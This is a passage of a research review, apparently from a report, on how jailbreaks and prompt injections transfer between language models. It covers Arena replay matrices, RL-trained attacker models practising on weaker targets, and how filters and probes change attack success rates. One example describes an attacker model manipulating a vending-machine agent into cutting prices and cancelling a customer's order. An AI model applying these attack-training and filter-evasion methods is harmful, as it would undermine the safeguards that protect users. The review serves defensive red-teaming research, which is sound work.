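Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and therefore works on many models. They argue that attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies that fail against stronger ones. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, says more cautiously that the most widely effective attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share.

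The same lopsided pattern could arise even if strong and weak attacks worked in the same way. Suppose attack strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Any attack above 40 breaks Qwen, and any attack above 98 breaks Opus. Every attack that breaks Opus then also breaks Qwen, but only one in 30 of the attacks that break Qwen also breaks Opus. The strong attacks could just be more persuasive or better disguised than the weak ones, without exploiting anything deeper.

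This simple model still assumes that an attack that works on one AI model tends to work on others. If the weaknesses of Opus and Qwen were unrelated, an attack that broke Opus would be no more likely than any other to break Qwen. The replay is therefore good evidence that models share weaknesses, though it does little to show that strong attacks differ in kind from weaker ones.

Other results from the Arena support the same conclusion. The largest group of nearly identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which would be very unlikely if each model had its own separate flaws. The three strategies that transferred best each succeeded about 30% of the time, and the strategy that had done best in the competition itself succeeded 27% of the time. One might expect larger differences if strong attacks relied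 on special strategies. However, most of the attacks in that comparison came from weak models, so it could easily have missed whatever is distinctive about the few that broke Opus.

### How selection may exaggerate the pattern

There were only 44 Opus attacks. If they were independent, the 95% interval would be about 30% to 59% for the lowest transfer rate (44%) and about 67% to 90% for the highest (81%). They were probably not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap with the Qwen attacks.

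A more serious problem is that the two models' attacks come from different scenarios. People broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted in the competition, and those were probably easy for every model. Any attack from an easy scenario will look transferable. Qwen's 276 attacks, at no more than nine per scenario, must cover at least 31 scenarios, including many where nobody broke Opus.

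A fairer comparison would use only the scenarios in which at least one attack on Opus had succeeded. If the attacks found on Qwen were spread evenly across scenarios, roughly 90 of them would belong to this group, and at most one of those 90 worked on Opus. Their true success rate on Opus would then very probably be below about 6%. So the mix of scenarios may have inflated the success rate of attacks found on Opus when they were replayed on weaker models, but it can't explain why attacks found on Qwen failed on Opus.

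Participants also carried ideas between models. Someone who broke Gemini could try the same text on Opus a minute later, so an attack recorded against Opus may well have been developed on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this could inflate the transfer rates. Their duplicate check compared only attacks on the same model in the same scenario, so identical text could enter the collection once as an Opus attack and again as a Gemini attack. Replaying the Opus copy on Gemini would then just repeat the original Gemini attack.

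Attackers' skill is also confounded with the source model. The people who broke Opus were presumably better attackers than most of those who broke Qwen, and their attacks might have transferred well from any source model. Gray Swan could check this by comparing attacks that the same person wrote for the same scenario on both models. If that person's Qwen attacks worked on Opus much more often than other people's Qwen attacks did, practising on a weak model would be less of a handicap than the matrix implies.

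None of this casts much doubt on the direction of the effect. Cai and colleagues built a defence on it, which runs each incoming prompt through several small models of at most a billion parameters and checks whether they respond harmfully before the large model receives the prompt. The system missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than a filter that examines only the prompt, although the benefit varied widely between tests. Jailbreaks written for large models evidently have some effect on small ones. But models that small may have little resistance to any attack, so this is only modest evidence that large and small models share particular flaws.

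### Models from the same family

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes an earlier transfer matrix, from the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge. After a stricter AI judge had removed doubtful successes, Gray Swan kept up to five attacks for each model and behaviour and replayed the resulting 4,700 on 19 models. As in the Arena, attacks found on robust models transferred best, and weak models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. Models from the same developer also tended to have similar weaknesses. Attacks transferred particularly well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

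One attack template shows that a model's family can matter more than its overall robustness. The template worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the easiest models in the contest to break. If attacks and models differed only in strength, the template should have worked more often on Llama. Gray Swan picked out this template as a striking example, so it can't show how common such cases are.

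Attacks in the Arena did not transfer reliably between models of the same family. Those that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 no more than 10% of the time. Those that had broken Sonnet worked more often, but Sonnet was also the second most robust model in the competition, so either its family or its robustness could explain the result. An older or smaller Claude is probably a better source of attacks on a Claude model than an equally robust model from another developer, but neither matrix separates the effects of family and robustness well enough to prove it.

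Attacks that worked on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most transferable in the 2025 challenge. This is a little surprising for o3, because people succeeded against it about as often as against GPT-4o. The likely reason is that o3 was added late, so participants could bring attacks that had already worked on other models, and these would have transferred well. Alternatively, the late start may have made o3 look less robust than it was.

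Even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker with a large collection. When Gray Swan tried one of the collected attacks per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours, and the results were similar for two models that had not been in the contest. If each attack had an independent 3% chance of working, as in the example of the 200 attacks, someone who tried 100 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attacks overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 3%.

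### Strength and similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for measurements that predict transfer. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

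Angell and colleagues use these repeated answers to measure a prompt's strength, which is its average score over the ten answers, separately from its success, which is the score of the best one. If a prompt draws one fully harmful answer and nine refusals, its success is 1 but its strength is only 0.1. A single run would give this prompt either 1 or 0 on both measures.

To compare how two models represent text internally, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activity about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in each model. Two models count as similar if these sets of 100 largely overlap. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

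An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't rule it out. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues used further training to make the models in three pairs more alike, more attacks transferred, which suggests that similarity at least partly causes transfer.

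The finding may help explain why families share weaknesses, since related models often learn from the same data. But a tester cannot measure similarity to a closed model such as Claude without access to its internal activity. An attack's strength on the source model is easier to use, because anyone with a local model can run each attack ten times and then decide which ones to try elsewhere. All 20 models in the study were open-weight, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The study counted a prompt as successful on the target if any one of ten answers scored at least 0.5, so the results apply best to a persistent attacker.

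An attack's strength on one model may be a bad sign for transfer if software tuned the attack to that model. *JailBound* (2026) compared two sets of text attacks found on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The set optimised harder for success on that model transferred less well to every target. On the smallest Llama 3.2, for example, it worked 43.9% of the time, against 56.5% for the other set. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), describes a similar problem. Text attacks often fit the source model's way of generating answers too closely, and image attacks tend to rely on features specific to the source. Angell and colleagues mainly used ready-made strategies not tuned to their 20 models, so a high score was more likely to reflect a generally good attack.

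Transfer in *JailBound* was lowest on the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Gemini models in between. Among small open-weight models, neither family nor size reliably predicted transfer. Averaged over the two sets, the attacks worked 37.7% of the time on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 41.2% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though the source model was also a Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5-9B was among the most susceptible targets, so its high score for jailbreak robustness on aiXamine probably did owe a lot to familiar prompts.

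### From a small model to GPT-5

The image that Cui and colleagues created on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model worked well on other small open-weight models. On one set of requests, it raised their average compliance from 6% to 52%. It also had some effect on small commercial models, raising compliance from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku.

It had almost no effect on two much larger models. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the requests without any attack and 26% with the image. Two older kinds of image attack left the rate at 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with an attack image (16% to 20%) than without one (30%). Every rate is an even percentage, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. If so, GPT-5's rise was one extra answer. The 26% alone would greatly overstate how often the attack transferred, because GPT-5 complied almost as often without it.

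Cui and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-5 and Claude to the difference in size between these models and the source model. They found that transfer improved with a larger source or a smaller target, but they tested this only on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Better safety training could explain the failure equally well, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of size.

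Some attacks transfer from an open-weight model to a frontier one, but their success varies by target. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks found on gpt-oss-120b reached 70% success on GPT-5 but under 20% on two Claude models. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, so similarities between them may be part of the reason, but they can't fully explain the difference because the attacks also reached 70% on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Testing only GPT-5 or only Claude would have given a misleading impression of how well attacks found on open-weight models transfer.

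### The wording and the idea

A replay tests whether one exact text works on another model. If the text fails, the idea behind it may still work. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected. They treated published attacks as a source of mechanisms because they believe the mechanism, rather than the exact wording, transfers.

This is plausible, since a provider can train a model to recognise a well-known prompt much more easily than it can remove the weakness that the prompt exploits. But Timm and colleagues offer it as an expectation and give no success rates for the original texts. Their results also show that some mechanisms transfer better than others. Some raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised them in some cases and had no effect or lowered them in others. The new versions produced no universal jailbreaks on Claude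 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new form was not enough against the strongest models, at least for attacks that did not adapt.

A failed replay doesn't show why the attack failed. Of the 200 attacks in the earlier example, 194 failed on the target. Some may have failed because of a detail, such as a phrase that the target's developer had trained it to notice, and a small edit might make them work. Others may depend on a weakness that the target doesn't have. The 3% transfer rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker would do by repeatedly revising the attacks against the target.

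An experiment could test this by giving one group a set of failed attacks and a fixed number of attempts to rework them on the target. A second group would get the same scenarios and number of attempts, but no attacks to start from. If the first group did better, the ideas behind the attacks had carried over even though the wording had not. The experiment would need attacks from both a weak and a robust source, because the ideas behind Qwen attacks may be as limited as their wording.

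### Why Gray Swan could publish 95 of the attacks

Gray Swan shares most of the Arena's attacks only with AI developers and government institutes, but it published 95 that had worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. Other researchers can use these attacks to try out the competition's software on real examples. The attacks should be little help to an attacker against Claude, GPT or Gemini.

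The risk is low but not zero. The replay tried each attack only once on each model, including ten closed models. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each closed model would fail on all ten about 60% of the time, so some of the 95 may work occasionally. Readers could also rework the ideas behind the attacks. The danger is more direct for people who use Qwen itself, since nobody can update the copies that others have already downloaded. But an attacker could find similar attacks on a local copy of Qwen without Gray Swan's help.

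If these 95 were all the Qwen attacks that failed on every closed model, then the other 181, about two-thirds, worked on at least one. Some closed models were weak too, with Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falling to about half of the whole collection. The published attacks are therefore an unusually harmless sample. Replaying them on closed models to estimate how well Qwen attacks transfer will give an answer close to zero, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had failed on all of those models.

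## Training AI attackers on weaker targets first

Researchers have trained AI attackers on a weak model and then tested them on a strong one, which the studies of human attackers did not do. Practice on a weaker target was either very valuable or almost useless, depending on which weaker model was used. In the clearest experiment, from September 2026, an attacker that practised first on GPT-5-nano broke GPT-5.6-Luna in 87.5% of test cases, compared with 1.4% for one that practised first on GPT-4o-mini.

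### Targets that are too hard or too easy

These attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an attack, software scores it by whether it worked, and training makes the attacker more likely to write whatever succeeded.

In a common version of the method, the attacker makes a batch of K attempts at the same test case, and the software scores each attempt against the batch average. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeed. Each success scores about +1.5 and each failure about −0.7, so training pushes the attacker towards the three that worked. If all ten fail or all ten succeed, every attempt is average and scores zero.

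Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a batch is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that the batch contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful batches, K = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 99% | 10% |

A target is therefore no more useful when 1% of attempts succeed than when 99% do, and any success rate in the broad middle is fine.

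The formula applies to each test case separately, so an average success rate can mislead. If attempts succeed half the time on every case, 99.8% of batches are useful. If attempts always succeed on half the cases and never on the other half, the average is the same but no batch is useful.

An attacker that rarely succeeds is easier to train than one that never does. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out that a success reveals a real weakness, while a failure only rules out one approach. Their training method gives rare successes extra weight and keeps the attacker from settling too early on one kind of attack. Against an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist injections, the resulting attacker succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 5% for an attacker trained the standard way. The extra weighting doesn't help if the attacker never succeeds.

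### The choice of stepping stones

Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They used the PISmith method to train a small attacker, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and changed only the sequence of targets. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt injection cases in which an agent shops, manages code on GitHub or handles everyday tasks. The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases and made ten attempts at each case in the test.

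| Practice targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Luna together | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Terra together | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

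A quick test before the final stage explains the two Terra results at the bottom. The attacker that had practised only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 of its attempts on Terra. Its true success rate was probably below about 0.2%, though not necessarily zero. After also practising on Luna, the attacker succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts on Terra.

Those successes were concentrated in 11 of the 180 cases. If all the cases had been equally hard, a 1.9% success rate would have made about 17% of ten-attempt batches useful. At most 6% were useful, but that was enough for training to raise ASR@10 to 45.0%, so practice on a weaker target only has to get the attacker to succeed sometimes on the next one.

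It is less clear why GPT-5-nano worked and GPT-4o-mini did not. GPT-5-nano is harder to attack. In the *PISmith* tests on AgentDojo, another injection benchmark, ASR@10 was 38% against GPT-5-nano and 78% against GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-nano also belongs to the GPT-5 series, like Luna and Terra, so either its robustness or its family could explain the result. Testing an equally robust model from another developer would help separate the two explanations.

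Results from a year earlier suggest that success against one model does not always carry over to another in the same family. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) developed the method of training on an easy and a hard target together. An attacker that practised only on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded every time on Llama and never on GPT-4o. An attacker trained on both at once succeeded on GPT-4o 98% of the time. An attacker that practised on Llama and GPT-5-mini broke GPT-5-mini 92% of the time but never broke the larger GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 to the practice targets brought success on GPT-5 to 72%. The same general approach, with Llama as the only easy target, failed against both Luna and Terra.

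Wen and colleagues also found that an attacker can train too long on an easy target. Partway through training on the easy model, their attacker occasionally found strategies that worked on the robust one, but with more training it became too specialised. Training for less time on GPT-4o-mini might therefore have prepared the attacker for Luna better than the 1.4% suggests.

Yin and colleagues give one score for each sequence and no range across repeated runs. Wen and colleagues saw attackers settle on different strategies when training restarted from a different random seed, so the scores could vary between runs. The gap between 1.4% and 87.5% is unlikely to be luck alone, but it isn't a precise measure of how much better GPT-5-nano is. The attacker that reached 45.0% on Terra also had an extra stage of training. More practice on GPT-5-nano might have helped too, though that seems unlikely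 after 1,800 straight failures.

Weakened copies of a single model are a cleaner way to vary difficulty because the targets all belong to the same family. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses three such copies, ordered from weakest to strongest. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) moves the attacker to a harder copy each time its average score reaches a set level, and ends with the unmodified model. The comparison with direct training suggests that this helps when successes are rare. But making the copies requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider cannot make an easier copy of Claude.

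### What carried over to new models

Without training it further, Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker that had finished training on Terra against models it had never practised on.

| New target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with added injection training | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
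| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Before training, the same attacker had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on Muse Spark and zero on five other models (the researchers did not report a figure for Sol). The trained attacker did slightly better on the newer GPT-6-Luna than on Terra. It transferred much better than replayed attacks from a weak model usually do, probably because it writes a new attack for each case. However, the targets did not include any Claude models, which have been among the hardest for people to break.

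Against Sol, the attacker's success was mostly limited to GitHub tasks, the kind it had trained on. It broke 16.7% of those cases, but only 2.5% of the everyday tasks and 3.3% of the shopping tasks. Transfer to a different benchmark, AgentDojo, was also uneven. The attacker broke Terra in 29.9% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 17.7% for office work to 91.4% for tasks in the messaging app Slack.

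An older version of a model can be a very good practice target for the next one. Additional training on Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's ASR@10 on Muse Spark 1.3 from 22.0% to 73.9%, even though Meta had reported that the new version resisted injections better. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that an attacker that had practised on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 36% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet. In the other direction, the rate was only 8%.

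The range of training tasks matters as well as the choice of model. When *PISmith* added a second set of agent tasks to the attacker's training, ASR@10 against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 38% to 75%. A tester who saw only the first figure might have attributed it to the model's defences, when it was partly due to the attacker's narrow training.

### When the target outgrows the attacker

Many testers, human or AI, are less capable than the models they attack, at least on benchmarks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how much this matters for jailbreaks. They tested 22 open-weight models with their safeguards removed against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. The attackers, which had not been trained to attack, used four existing jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.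 For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

The targets date from 2023 to early 2025 and range from Vicuna and Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even the best are well behind current models. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable attackers did better on average, and more capable targets were harder to break. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was high while the attacker was well ahead, fell steeply as the target caught up and overtook it, and levelled off near zero. The researchers define the capability gap as the attacker's score minus the target's, after converting both to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Their typical curve is

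log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast how a human attacker would do, on the assumption that the person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast success for the human |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast is quite fragile. It treats a person as a language model with the same test score, but no human took part in the study. It also depends on tiny differences between high scores, since raising the score from 95% to 99% cuts the forecast by a factor of about 15. A few badly written questions could account for much of that gap.

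The three sizes of Llama 2 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not fit the curve. All four were much more robust than their test scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the overall fit. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 was overcautious and that Meta had trained the small Llama 3 to resist attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend.

Newer results weaken the forecast further. *AutoPI* (2026) chose its two targets from different model families, reasoning that family matters more for robustness than raw capability. The three Claude models Franco tested did not get steadily harder to break with each release, although a change of attacker complicates that comparison.

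Training the attacker matters even more. Yin and colleagues' attacker has only four billion parameters, but training raised its success rate against Terra from zero to 45.0%. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their approach might miss a weak model that training had turned into a strong attacker. One study tested jailbreaks and the other injections, so the newer one doesn't refute the curve for untrained attackers. But an attacker's benchmark score is a poor measure of how well it could attack after training.

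### GPT-Red and its improving opponents

OpenAI's GPT-Red (July 2026) shows the effect of training more clearly because it started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it to attack, using about as much computing power as it had used for the same kind of training on recent GPT-5 models. According to *GPT-Red*, the trained attacker and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier of ten data-theft tasks, but only the trained attacker kept making progress on the harder ones.

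Yin and colleagues chose their practice targets by hand. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defender models, so GPT-Red's targets got harder as they learned. GPT-Red earned a reward when its final attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. GPT-Red's success rate against a defender dipped whenever that defender learned to stop an attack, then recovered as GPT-Red found another.

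Training against a variety of defenders was important. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When OpenAI trained the attacker but left the defender unchanged, the attacker did well mainly against that defender. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. An early version practised on nine fixed models, and the attacks it found for one often failed on another. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers.

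OpenAI replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on earlier GPT-5 versions that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often, in line with the Arena replays. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5, so this result does not show that practising on old models is enough for attacking new ones.

The comparison with people used OpenAI's own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, also called *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The 13% is probably the average for individual human attacks, because the technical paper describes the results as average success rates. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, since people broke 35% of them on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest. If 13% is an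 average, the comparison shows that one GPT-Red attack is far more likely to work than one human attack, but not that GPT-Red would beat all the Arena's participants combined.

Part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to test an attack on the target and revise it before submitting. An untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without this ability and did much better with it. The humans could also test attacks in a chat first, but presumably did so far less persistently.

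SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human. Red teaming takes more than this skill, and OpenAI notes that people may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red would not consider. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* adds that GPT-Red is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still catch things it misses.

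GPT-Red is also a rare example of an attacker that practised on a stand-in and then attacked a live system. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a close simulation of this agent, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was a much closer match than most testers could get, so this is a favourable case for transfer.

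OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker, which never practised on Sol, still broke it in 7.3% of AgentDyn cases. The tests are too different to compare the rates directly, but a model's resistance to the attacker it trained against is weak evidence of how well it will resist a different one.

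### Do people learn the same way?

One reason to apply these results to people is that beginners would rarely succeed against a robust model. Someone who made 20 attempts at the Arena's average success rates would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once on Opus 4.5 and an 83% chance on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 20 failures, a beginner would struggle to tell which changes were improvements. A target on which every attempt succeeds is not much better, because the beginner has no reason to try anything new.

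People could also become too specialised, as Wen and colleagues' attackers did on the easy model. After weeks on one training chatbot, a learner may know its quirks very well and little else. The GPT-Red results suggest practising on several different targets, which seems sensible for people too.

The main objection is that a person can learn far more from a failed attempt than Yin and colleagues' attacker could, since it received only a score of one or zero. A person can see that an agent began the forbidden action and then stopped, or that it objected to one detail of the request. They can learn from these near misses even if no attack on the target has ever succeeded. GPT-Red had some of this information, often including the defender's full response. In a related OpenAI test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack in light of the responses worked better than making the same number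 of independent attempts.

People can also learn from explanations and from each other. The AI attacker needed practice on Luna to get its first few successes on Terra, but a colleague's write-up might give a human tester the same start in an afternoon. Panfilov and colleagues, discussing their own forecast, similarly describe humans as lifelong learners who carry a discovery from one problem to the next. People also have to learn from far fewer attempts. PISmith's standard training run used 15,000 queries to the target, while the average user of the Crucible training site made 128 attempts.

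On balance, the analogy supports choosing a practice target on which attacks sometimes succeed, and moving on before success becomes routine. It doesn't show that people need to work through models in a particular order. The quick test that Yin and colleagues ran before the Terra stage is worth copying if the tester has permission to attack the next model. One success in that test is a good sign, but the tester can conclude little from a few dozen failures.

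An experiment could also test the analogy by starting some learners on an easier model and others on the frontier model, then showing half of each group the target's full responses and the other half only whether each attack had worked. If starting on the easier model helped only the learners who saw bare results, the AI experiments would be weak evidence about ordinary practice, in which people can read the replies.

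## What a production system adds to the model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for everyone else. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 out of 16 markers of progress, while Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same tasks.

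On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.56 markers. A tester trying to attack Fable 5 may therefore spend part of the session attacking Opus 4.8. Users see a message when this happens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The first flag came after 27 turns on average, so a tester who stopped after ten could easily conclude there was no filter.

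### Hidden instructions

A local model has whatever system prompt the tester gives it, which is often none. Products usually have one, and it can change how the model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled such requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations.

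Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same effect. Without the claude.ai system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 had got worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely fixed this by rewriting the system prompt. A tester who used only the API would have reported a problem that claude.ai users mostly no longer had.

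Hidden instructions in a product don't always have a measurable effect. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to every file that its coding agent, Claude Code, read, so that the model would consider whether the contents were malicious. By the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had concluded that the reminder no longer measurably improved security for any model in Claude Code, and removed it. Copying a product's system prompt to a small local model is a reasonable first step, but the prompt may have more or less effect there than in the product.

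### Filters

Anthropic's earlier research found that a protected system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its filters, so practising on a model without them leaves out the main obstacle.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much work it takes to get past several versions of Anthropic's filters. They asked red-teamers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

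| Filters | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, with separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the output together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 0 |

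*The red-teamers reported their own hours.*

Most people do far less than this, and they would learn almost nothing about filters like these from a few hundred failed attempts.

The differences between the versions are less certain than they look. If the filter that reads input and output together were no better than the older pair, it would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time by chance. The zero in the last row applies only to the bounty programme, since experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then built a production version, and more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no method that worked on all eight questions. The production version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, so the extra protection did not come from blocking more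 users.

The production version includes a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the model it protects, so a tester can't simply move it to another model. Text filters are easier to imitate. Meta's LlamaFirewall, for example, is open source, and according to VentureBeat (2026) it cut the success rate of injections on the public AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. Someone with a local model could put these filters around it and practise against a layered system, though probably a much weaker one than Anthropic's.

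Timm and colleagues recommend screening inputs, outputs and the model's reasoning separately, so that one filter can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when their misses are unrelated, and 10% when they miss exactly the same attacks. A tester therefore can't work out the combined miss rate from each filter's miss rate alone.

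### Opus 4.8 with and without its safeguards

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has the most detailed figures on prompt injection before and after safeguards are added. The safeguards include probes trained to detect injections.

| Opus 4.8, thinking on | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser, share of scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 62.8% | 3.9% |
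| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, share of attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The safeguards made a large difference in the browser but little when the model operated a computer through its screen. The apparent rise in the last row comes from a single test case out of 14, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them.

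In coding, the safeguards blocked most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they helped much less against repeated attempts. This was even clearer for Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. Safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 45.3% to 8.7%, but the attacker broke every scenario within 200 attempts with or without them. The attacker did have an advantage in these coding tests, because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios.

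Safeguards can also change which model looks safer. Without them, browser attacks had a success rate of 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. With them, the rates were 0.5% and 2.4%. Mythos Preview lost its large lead, though the reversal may be luck, since it comes down to about five broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 and eight for Mythos Preview, out of 129.

The 0.5% figure probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. The red-teamers developed their attacks on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on Opus 4.8, so the attackers never adapted to the newer model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July the rate had fallen to zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

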